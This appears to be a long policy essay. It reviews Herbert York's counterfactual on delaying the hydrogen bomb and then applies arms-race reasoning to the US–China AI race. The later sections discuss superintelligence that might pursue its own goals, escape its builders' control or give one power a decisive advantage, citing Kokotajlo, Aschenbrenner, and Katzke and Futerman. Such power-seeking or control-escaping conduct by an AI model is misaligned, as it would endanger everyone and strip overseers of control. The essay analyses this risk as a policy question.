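Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* what would have happened if Truman had taken the GAC's advice. In his scenario, the Soviet Union ignores the American example and continues its work on a hydrogen bomb. The United States improves its fission bombs, continues small fusion experiments and does theoretical work on larger ones. It begins a crash programme when it detects the Soviet test of August 1953. This is close to the position that Galison and Bernstein attribute to Fermi.

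York describes a likely case and a "worst plausible" one. They differ only in when the Soviet Union gets a two-stage bomb.

| | What happened | York's likely case | York's worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet layered bomb | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First American two-stage test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet two-stage test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

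The later American date comes from taking the real programme's timeline and starting it after the Soviet test instead of after Truman's order. York thinks the United States would probably have moved faster than that. A Soviet test would have brought the programme broader support, scientists would have had results from the fusion experiments of 1951, and computers had improved greatly by 1953.

In York's worst plausible case, the first American test comes between two months before the Soviet one and five months after it. He considers this difference meaningless, because building a large number of weapons usually takes several years after a successful prototype, and the United States had more production capacity. In his likely case, Soviet scientists take longer without a successful American test to encourage them, and the United States remains well ahead. He argues that in either case the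 American stock of fission bombs, with King for the largest targets, would have kept the country safe.

York also mentions a better outcome, in which neither side had a two-stage bomb by the time Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. Both leaders were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been, and they might have agreed to stop. York thinks the chance of this was much less than even, but that the benefit would have been large enough to justify a small risk.

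### Objections to York's estimate

York compares first tests, which makes waiting look somewhat safer than it was. The Soviet bomb of 1955 was dropped from an aircraft, whereas Mike was a large piece of laboratory equipment. The United States took 16 months to get from Mike to Bravo. If it had started late and still needed those 16 months, its first two-stage device suitable for an aircraft would have come between January and August 1957, 14 to 21 months after the Soviet one. York could answer that the Americans would probably have gone straight to something like Bravo, since they already knew about solid fuel and had begun designing Bravo before they fired Mike. That would reduce the gap, though perhaps not to a few months.

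His estimate also depends on the warning from the August 1953 Soviet test of a layered bomb, which came more than two years before the Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb. Nobody in January 1950 could have counted on that warning. The Americans themselves never tested a layered bomb on the way to Mike. If Soviet scientists had also skipped that step, and the United States had started only in November 1955, the first American test would have come in August 1958, assuming the work took the same 33 months as it did from Truman's order to Mike.

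This is much closer to what Strauss feared. According to The New York Review of Books, he saw no reason to believe the Soviet Union would give the United States time to catch up if the Americans started work on a hydrogen bomb only after a successful Russian test. It is hard to see how a few early Soviet hydrogen bombs could have stopped the United States from catching up while it still had hundreds of fission bombs. But in a gap of nearly three years, the Soviet Union could have built many more than a few.

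A Soviet test could also serve as a warning only if the United States detected it. An overview in Physics Today notes that the first Soviet atomic test might have stayed secret if the American long-range detection system had not been ready in time. Within a month of the Soviet test in August 1953, a panel that included Bethe and Fermi had worked out from the fallout that the bomb involved a substantial fusion reaction but did not use the two-stage design.

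York also cannot safely assume that Americans would have had the two-stage idea on schedule in a different decade if it came from a series of accidents. The 1951 test that helped lead to it was part of the response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. But Soviet theorists found an answer within about two months of giving the problem their full attention in 1954, so the idea may have been less obscure than Bethe thought. Teller himself said that Bethe or Fermi could have found it if they had applied themselves.

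Both countries took about 20 months to get from the idea to a test. The Americans went from Teller and Ulam's report of March 1951 to Mike, and the Soviets from the spring of 1954 to their test in November 1955. A United States that had worked out the design on paper but built nothing would therefore have needed less than two years to respond. York's version of waiting, in which theoretical work continues, makes much more sense than one in which it stops.

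Bundy found York's case persuasive on technical grounds but not on political ones, because an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have damaged a president who had renounced the Super. Malenkov's speech shows how this might have happened. Without Mike, Americans would have heard in August 1953 that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb and they did not. Their government would have had to use secret evidence to explain that the Soviet device was not the important kind. The British panic of 1909, over German ships that turned out not to exist, suggests that the public would have received this explanation badly.

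Bundy concluded that Truman made the right choice on the evidence he had. This is compatible with York's finding, because York knew the dates of the Soviet tests and Truman did not. York's critics have a much better case that waiting would have damaged Truman politically than that it would have endangered the country.

### Did American tests help the Soviet programme?

York's likely case depends on a strong demonstration effect. He thinks Soviet scientists learned from the Mike test that a much better design existed, and that they may have learned something about how it worked from the fallout.

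Hirsch and Mathews explain that a two-stage explosion leaves traces in its debris from which a skilled scientist can tell that the fuel was highly compressed. Bethe called this compression the "key to the whole business". In 1960 British scientists told him that they had got the idea from Soviet debris that the United States had given them. Bethe thought the Soviets had probably learned from Mike the same way, and that three years was about the time they would have needed to study the debris and build a bomb, but he admitted he could not prove it.

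Soviet work after Mike counts against this theory. On 2 December 1952, a month after the test, Beria demanded "every effort" on the layered bomb, which was the wrong design. In November 1953 the government ordered a bigger version of it. Zeldovich and Sakharov proposed a two-stage bomb in January 1954, but their proposal lacked the key step. If Mike's fallout had given Soviet scientists the answer, they would hardly have spent more than a year pursuing other designs. Wellerstein and Geist add that even after they had their own two-stage design, the Soviet scientists were not sure that American bombs worked on the same principle.

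Bravo may have mattered more. Goncharov, who was working in Sakharov's group, recalls that news of the explosion in March 1954 renewed the search because it showed that the Americans had an effective method. By then the Soviet theorists had ruled out most of the alternatives, and they had the solution by April. The historian Gennady Gorelik doubts this account because he knows of no document showing that anyone in the Soviet project noticed in 1954 how much more powerful Bravo was than their own bomb. He thinks Sakharov found the idea independently. Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, suspects that another spy passed it on, but he has no document to support that either.

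If Goncharov is right, York was correct about the demonstration effect but overestimated Mike's part in it. A successful American test helped most when Soviet scientists had run out of other ideas and needed only to know that an answer existed. Even then, the test may not have saved them the two or three years that York supposed. They had given up on their version of the Super by the beginning of 1954 and were already considering a two-stage bomb six weeks before Bravo, so they might have found the answer on their own within another year or so.

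York assumed that the Soviet Union would test its layered bomb in August 1953 whatever Truman did. But if Truman's announcement brought forward the Soviet construction order, and Beria's alarm about Mike hurried the work, American restraint might have delayed that test too. The delay would also have postponed the warning on which the American programme in York's scenario depends, but the United States would have had more time before it needed that warning.

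### The proposal to postpone Mike

In the last months before the Mike test in 1952, a few people proposed a ban on testing. The State Department's panel of consultants on disarmament included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, the head of American military research during the war. At a meeting on 6 May, recorded in *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested telling the Soviet government the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised not to test one either. The United States would be able to tell whether the Soviets kept their word without inspecting Soviet territory.

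Bush offered this only as an example of the kind of arrangement he had in mind. John Ferguson, a State Department official, disliked it because the United States had been insisting that every disarmament agreement include inspection, and a ban without inspectors might make people think inspection was unnecessary. McMahon had made much the same objection to the pledge Fermi and Rabi had proposed.

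The panel also heard conflicting advice about the Soviet reaction. Bundy (1952), in *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*, enclosed minutes of its June meeting, which do not name the witnesses. A specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay American weapons because the Soviet Union would clearly develop them anyway. One of the scientists expected American success to greatly stimulate Soviet work, and did not believe that the Soviet Union would necessarily have gone ahead without it. The specialist was right that a Soviet project was already under way, but American success did stimulate it, at least if Goncharov's account of Bravo is accurate.

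Bush took his case to Acheson, who would not try to stop a test with so much technical and political momentum behind it. Nobody proposed a test ban to Truman. Somebody did suggest postponing Mike until after the presidential election, which was three days later, but Truman thought this would let politics interfere with national security.

At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, Bush called the decision to go ahead with the Mike test "a grave error". He believed the test had ended the chance of the only agreement he thought possible, one in which any violation would be immediately obvious. Oppenheimer had also wanted a delay, partly because he expected the Soviets to learn a lot from the debris. Bush had reason to worry about this too, because he had led the review that used fallout from the first Soviet atomic bomb to work out how it was made. As far as anyone can tell, Soviet scientists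 did not manage to do the same with Mike's debris.

Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, argued thirty years later that Truman should have had a third option in 1950, besides racing ahead and giving up. The United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests while continuing its research. This was essentially the Fermi–Rabi pledge with tighter wording, and Bundy found no sign that any official had studied it. He objected that nobody had tried, though he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted or that a ban would have lasted forever.

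Later events support Bush and Bundy on detection. McMahon had heard in 1949 that distant instruments could not recognise a fusion reaction, but in 1953 American scientists used such instruments to recognise one.

A ban would also have been less risky for the United States in 1952 than in 1950, because by 1952 it had the two-stage design and was building Mike. If it had finished the device and kept it in storage, it could have answered a Soviet violation within months. The United States would have given up little of its lead, and the Soviet Union would not have seen a successful test.

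For the same reason, the Soviet Union had little incentive to agree. A ban would have left the Americans with an untested bomb they had good reason to trust, while Soviet designers were still working on theirs, which they planned to test in March 1953. Stalin would probably have suspected a trap, if Sakharov was right about him. The two sides would also have had trouble deciding which experiments to forbid, since the United States had already set off small fusion reactions in 1951. The United States would have risked little by making an offer, because it could have gone ahead with Mike after a refusal, but the chance of success was low.

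### What happened to the American lead

Britain's lead in battleships seemed to shrink as soon as the new type arrived, but the American lead in bombs did not shrink in the same way. The United States had 56 atomic bombs in January 1949. According to figures its government later declassified, it had about 170 at the end of that year, 841 at the end of 1952 and 2,422 at the end of 1955. Western estimates put the Soviet stock at about 50 in 1952 and 200 in 1955. The American advantage therefore fell only from about 17 to 1 to about 12 to 1 over the three years after Mike, while the gap in the number of bombs nearly tripled.

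Moving first increased the American lead in explosive power for a while. The total yield of the American stockpile rose from about 50 megatons at the end of 1952 to nearly 2,900 three years later, mostly because of hydrogen bombs. By then the Soviet Union had only just tested its first two-stage bomb.

The older American bombs remained as destructive as before. Because every hydrogen bomb contains a fission bomb, the factories and materials used to make them were also useful for the new weapon, whereas Britain could not convert a *Majestic*-class battleship into a *Dreadnought*.

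A rival with hydrogen bombs needed fewer bombs to match the American stock. In the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of Defense (Foster)* of early 1952, Foster thought that about 100 deliverable thermonuclear weapons would have the greatest possible military significance. McMahon estimated that one hydrogen bomb did the work of 23 atomic bombs. By that estimate, 100 would match 2,300 atomic bombs, nearly as many bombs as the United States had built by the end of 1955. To that extent, the new weapon did devalue the American stock.

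But much of that would have happened without the hydrogen bomb. One witness told the disarmament panel in June 1952 that a single improved fission bomb could already destroy any American city except a few of the largest. A Soviet stock of 200 such bombs could have removed most of the safety that Americans got from having ten times as many. The United States was therefore giving up an advantage it would have lost anyway, whereas Britain's older battleships might have kept their full value for several more years.

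How much sooner the American advantage ended depends on which of York's cases is closer to the truth. In his likely case, the American decision to go ahead in 1950 brought forward the first Soviet multimegaton bomb by one to three years. In his worst plausible case, the decision did not hasten the Soviet bomb, and it gave the United States a three-year lead it would not otherwise have had.

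## How far the argument carries over to AI

A few writers on artificial intelligence have used the *Dreadnought* as an example, usually in a sentence or two. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2019) lists it among the ships that made earlier fleets obsolete, meaning that one new ship could have beaten all the old ones combined. The *Dreadnought* could not have done that, because a fleet of older battleships had plenty of guns that could damage it. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls dreadnoughts a classic case of a technology that sparked an arms race before the First World War, though Germany had passed the two laws that founded its battle fleet before Fisher took office.

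*Are you really in a race?*, an essay by Haydn Belfield about mistaken arms races, mentions the *Dreadnought* as a possible case of a country judging its rivals correctly, but focuses more on cases where the United States misjudged its own. American scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Germany had decided against a large programme in 1942. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961 it found that there were only four, when the United States had about forty. The *Dreadnought* falls between these mistakes and a correct judgement, since other navies wanted such ships but none was close to finishing one.

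*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the *Dreadnought* relied on electrical communications and range finders to aim its heavy guns together. It compares AI to electricity, which changed warfare through many uses that few people had foreseen. A paper by OpenAI similarly argues that general-purpose technologies have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

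Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* blames the United States for starting a vast arms race by building the hydrogen bomb instead of seeking international control. It leaves out the Soviet project, which had official backing from 1948. Writers on AI more often cite the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks the American lead in AI has created a similar period, and that China may be tempted to act before the lead grows. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) treats the same monopoly as a warning, because the race that followed put the United States in greater danger than ever before. Klare (2025) cites the summer of 1945, when Los Alamos sped up its work on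 the atomic bomb after the defeat of Germany, the rival that had justified it.

None of these writers divides the case for moving first into the five premises or tests each one on AI, so the comparisons below between AI and the two historical cases are this report's own unless credited to a named writer.

### What leaders say about their rivals

American politicians and executives often justify fast AI development by pointing to China. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect several examples of this reasoning before arguing against it. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". Vice President J. D. Vance has warned that if the country paused to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has said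 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

AI companies make similar statements. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in May 2026 that it was "essential" for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments. In the passages that Ferguson quotes, the company wanted American policy "to lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities", meaning what the most advanced models can do.

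These statements mostly assume that China would build the most powerful systems even if the United States held back. Vance comes closest to saying so. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* finds this typical of people who favour racing. They more often claim that China would race anyway than argue that an American programme is worthwhile even if it provokes a Chinese one.

The claim that rivals would build the technology anyway is more convincing from a single company than from the American government. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be building similar systems, whereas if every American company stopped, the nearest competitors would be behind and have nobody to copy. But the claim is less convincing from the leading company, because the others may be moving quickly partly to keep up with it.

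### Whether a rival would get there soon

The first premise, that the new thing is feasible, is easy to accept for the next AI model. The best score on an index of model capabilities, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A developer planning a somewhat better model is much like Fisher, who wanted more of the heavy guns that battleships already had.

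Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is more like the Super in 1949. Many experts think it can be built, but nobody has shown how to build it safely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since shortened quickly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were openly discussing the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

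Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reported in spring 2026 that the lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones had fallen from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three months. The *Dreadnought* and the first American two-stage bomb each went about three years before a rival had something similar.

A short gap does not prove that China would have reached the same point alone, because a company can stay three months behind by copying the leader. It would slow down if the leader stopped producing things to copy. The second premise is about what a rival would do if the leader did nothing, so China's independent plans are better evidence. Rendall and his co-authors see no sign in China's public statements or actions that it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear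 arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence.

Supporters of racing can reply that this evidence comes from what China shows the world. The American Mind's *America Is Winning the AI Race* argues that the United States knows little about Chinese progress and that China wants it to be overconfident, so "the only safe margin is a widening one". A secret programme could exist, but anyone who reasons this way would want to widen the lead whatever the evidence, as Foster did in 1952 when he could "only assume" that Soviet scientists were level with American ones.

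A rival's strength is harder to judge in AI than in ships or missiles, which can be counted. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but not the ones they keep to themselves. The inputs are easier to see, because an AI project on the scale needed for superintelligence would require large data centres, a lot of electricity and many specialists, all of which are hard to hide. But Britain had similar evidence in 1909, when it knew that German yards were collecting material early, and it still forecast far too many German ships.

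### How quickly others copy

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Unlike earlier models, o1 worked through a question at length before answering. Researchers had suspected that using more computing power on each answer would help, but they did not know how well it would work on a large scale. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had built o1. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

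| Leader's system | First comparable system from a rival | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought*, December 1906 | *Nassau*, October 1909 | 34 months |
| Mike test, November 1952 | Soviet two-stage bomb, November 1955 | 36 months |
| o1, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

Arbel and Tokson regard o1 as the most important example of a leader helping its rivals catch up. They argue that o1 showed its approach worked, and that competitors then redirected their efforts towards it. Goncharov recalled the American Bravo test of 1954 having much the same effect on Soviet scientists.

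R1 came only four months after o1, so DeepSeek may well have been working on reasoning models before September. If so, o1 encouraged an existing project, and R1 might have appeared only slightly later without it. Similarly, Britain's example certainly affected the all-big-gun ships Germany built, but historians disagree about how much it changed their timing.

AI companies also give away more than the fact that something works. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta released its Llama models for anyone to download, and DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on them. A competitor can also train its own model on answers from a leader's model, a method called distillation. Germany had no comparable way to learn from the *Dreadnought*. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling its models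 through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

Some technologies are much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, where the leaders have kept their advantage for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investment and practical skills that nobody can learn from a published paper. AI developers need the chips these machines make, so the United States has an advantage in AI that is harder to copy than its models.

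Fast copying weakens the case for moving first, because the leader gains only a few months. It also makes waiting safer. If DeepSeek could follow OpenAI in four months, an American company with more chips should be able to follow DeepSeek at least as quickly. After R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Waiting for a rival to move and then catching up was Sir Baldwin Walker's policy for warships. In AI, it would fail if a few months' lead was enough to put a rival permanently ahead.

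### What a new model devalues

An AI leader has less existing stock to lose than Britain had in 1905, because its models go out of date in months whether or not it replaces them. Asia Society notes that in 2025 the most popular model on Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month. A company that held back a better model to protect sales of an older one would probably lose those sales to a competitor. The replacement effect that made Arrow's monopolist reluctant to innovate should therefore be weak.

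Chips, data centres and skilled staff are the more durable assets, and most of them are just as useful for the next model. Anthropic estimated that with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In this respect a new AI model resembles the hydrogen bomb, whose builders could use the factories and materials they already had for fission bombs.

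A leader could still undercut itself by revealing a method that made computing power less important. Arbel and Tokson think OpenAI did this with o1. They argue that the American lead had depended mostly on chips, data and money, but that o1 moved the competition towards clever algorithms, where Chinese companies could do well. This is the closest recent parallel in AI to the *Dreadnought*, though Arbel and Tokson do not mention the ship. But reasoning models like o1 also need a lot of computing power, so the Americans' chips kept much of their value.

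Some AI systems also threaten the country that builds them once others copy them. In 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use. Ferguson reports that Anthropic expected others, including foreign programmes, to match Mythos within six to 18 months. The company gave more than 50 large organisations early access so they could protect themselves.

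The United States has a lot of valuable software that a rival could attack, just as in 1949 it had many large ports that a ship carrying a Super could reach. In AI, however, it could use its head start to fix some of the weaknesses before a rival could exploit them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls the first-mover advantage in this field "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*.

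### Whether coming second would do lasting harm

Many supporters of racing believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". The Lowy Institute traces the phrase to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which used it to mean a technological lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". The leading country might use cyberattacks to disable its enemy's command systems, or let the AI improve itself until nobody else could catch up.

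Kokotajlo argues that a short lead in AI might be enough to conquer the world. He thinks a great power in the industrial era could have done so with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's. If AI made progress 10 times faster, a country would need a lead of only three years, and if it made progress 100 times faster, about four months. He expects the leading project to keep its discoveries secret while using everything that others publish, so its lead could grow even if the rest of the world combined made more discoveries.

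By Kokotajlo's figures, a three-month lead would be worth 2.5 to 25 years of industrial-era progress. Even at the fastest rate, today's gap would therefore be worth just under 30 years. His *Dreadnought* example also shows how hard it is to judge what a technological lead is worth, because he overestimated what one ship could do to an older fleet. He was cautious about the conclusion himself and put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 per cent or more.

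Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be entering a cycle in which each generation helps build a better one, because coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade unless developers collectively agree to slow down. That is about ten times the usual pace, which is the bottom of Kokotajlo's range.

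A leading AI model is both a product and a tool for building more models, so a developer that falls behind may also become slower at catching up. This did not happen with ships or bombs. A battleship did not help a dockyard build the next one, so Britain could let its fleet fall behind for a while and still have the shipyards to recover.

How much this matters depends on whether the follower gets the same help. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its research doubles in speed, and the follower continues at the old rate. A year later, the follower would need 15 months to reach the level the leader had already reached. But if the follower's research also doubles in speed when it reaches the leader's earlier level, it will stay three months behind. The difference between their best models would still be larger than before, because each month would bring twice as much progress.

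Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI is the best argument for a durable lead, but they doubt that the improvement would keep accelerating. Research usually brings diminishing returns, and developers would still need chips, factories and electricity. China is strong in some of these areas, including electricity generation and solar panel production. Their argument is more convincing about a lead that lasts for years than about the first few months of a rapid acceleration, when a leader might gain a great deal before it ran short of electricity.

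A lead in AI would also have to overcome nuclear weapons to be decisive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people destructive abilities. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. He adds that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Another contributor, Sarah Kreps, makes a case for accelerating AGI, suggesting that this could make relations between the great powers more stable.

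If Fearon is right, a country that came second could still deter an attack while it caught up. York made a similar argument about the American stock of fission bombs. Some analysts quoted by Rendall and his colleagues are less confident, because AI might one day find submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defence far more effective, and even the possibility could frighten a government.

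The leader would also need a plan for using its advantage before others caught up. *Winning Arms Races* asks supporters of a race what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two, and whether it would stand by as other countries copied it. Arbel and Tokson think the United States could make its victory permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival, or threatening to. Fisher drew the same conclusion when he wanted to attack the German fleet at Kiel.

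### A lead as time for safety

The best argument for racing is that a lead would let a country slow down for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the greatest danger would come from a close race in which neither side dared to slow down. With a comfortable lead, the United States could pause at the most dangerous point, work on alignment and still finish first. It could also negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

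This argument involves a danger that was largely absent from the two historical cases. The hydrogen bomb threatened everyone if countries used it, but a superintelligence might also pursue goals of its own, and its builders could lose control of it. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. In September 2026, Axios found insiders at leading AI companies who wanted someone to slow the race. One said, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

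Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on the size of the lead. An American company three months ahead of its closest Chinese competitor could spend at most three months on extra safety work before the competitor caught up, and perhaps less because other American companies are closer. The one-to-two-year lead Anthropic wants would leave much more time. But Anthropic hopes to get much of that lead through export controls on chips and measures against distillation, which would hold China back without requiring anyone to build a more dangerous model sooner.

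The leader would also have to be willing to use the time. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has shown little concern about alignment while pursuing global dominance in AI. They also point out that Aschenbrenner expected China not to attack before the United States succeeded or resist too strongly afterwards. A government with different priorities might behave differently. But anyone who proposes to win first and be careful later should explain who will make the leader slow down, and so far neither Congress nor the market has made it do so.

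### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. It argues that these assumptions make racing unwise. If China believed that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have good reason to attack the project before its completion. China might not attack if it did not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but that would be difficult. China might also hold off if it thought it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and leave no time to spare for safety.

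The second problem is control. An AI that could defeat the army of a superpower could also defeat the army of the country that built it. To gain such an advantage over everyone else, including their AI systems, it would probably have to improve extremely quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should think a loss of control more likely, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

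Their third objection is that the few people in charge of such a system would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, so a project meant to defend American democracy could end it.

In the paper's example, racing still makes sense for a government that thinks only about its own survival. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. It will hold back if its own risk rises above 20 per cent or the rival's chance falls below 10 per cent. A government therefore needs to know both numbers, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either.

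Katzke and Futerman use a game called a trust dilemma to show why both countries might prefer to stop. If neither country races, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Racing is the better choice only for a country that expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, a country would do better by racing no matter what the other did.

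With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. But this threshold depends on racing alone being worth only 2 points. If it were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. At 10 points or more, racing would never be worse than holding back. The main disagreement is therefore about how good it would be to win. Someone who expects the winner to control its AI and dominate the world peacefully sees a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who expects war or a loss of control sees a trust dilemma.

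In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. She imagines several cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Each horse might contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The cities are certainly racing, but that does not establish that any of them should want a horse inside its walls. The analogy is a useful reply to people who think a competitor's speed is enough reason to go faster. It does not help a city work out what is in the horse, or what to do if a neighbour's horse contains soldiers who will attack everyone.

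The main weakness in any case for stopping alone is that a Chinese superintelligence that escaped control would endanger Americans even if their own companies had stopped. Slowing down unilaterally would help if it slowed others too, or gave everyone more time to solve alignment, but otherwise it would only change who caused the disaster. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could argue that existing American atomic bombs would deter a Soviet attack, but nuclear weapons might not deter an AI with no country of its own.

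### Whether an agreement could stop it

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China would sign an agreement and then break it. American companies would obey because courts would enforce the rules, whereas the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind in models and chips, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it kept going. The institute compares this to German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under arms control agreements.

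Katzke and Futerman answer this kind of objection by relying on verification. They think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, partly because it would need so much equipment. This may be true of a separate government project like the one that built the atomic bomb. It is less plausible when private companies are developing the most powerful systems and selling them to the public, since the same data centre can serve customers and train the next model. Rendall and his co-authors add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Inspectors would find that much harder to detect than the hydrogen bomb tests Vannevar Bush wanted to ban in 1952.

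Governments and companies have taken less demanding steps. In June 2026, as Ferguson reports, Trump signed an order asking some AI companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. Six of the main companies backed the creation of the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, but it does not regulate them. Ferguson wants the United States and China to move towards AI arms control, but sees little sign of an agreement.

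A voluntary review does not require any company to give up a system it wants to build, so it offers little evidence about whether the United States and China could agree to stop short of superintelligence. Rendall and his colleagues suggest starting with joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if talks about limits failed. Such research would make it more likely that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to align it, and neither country would have to trust the other to stop.
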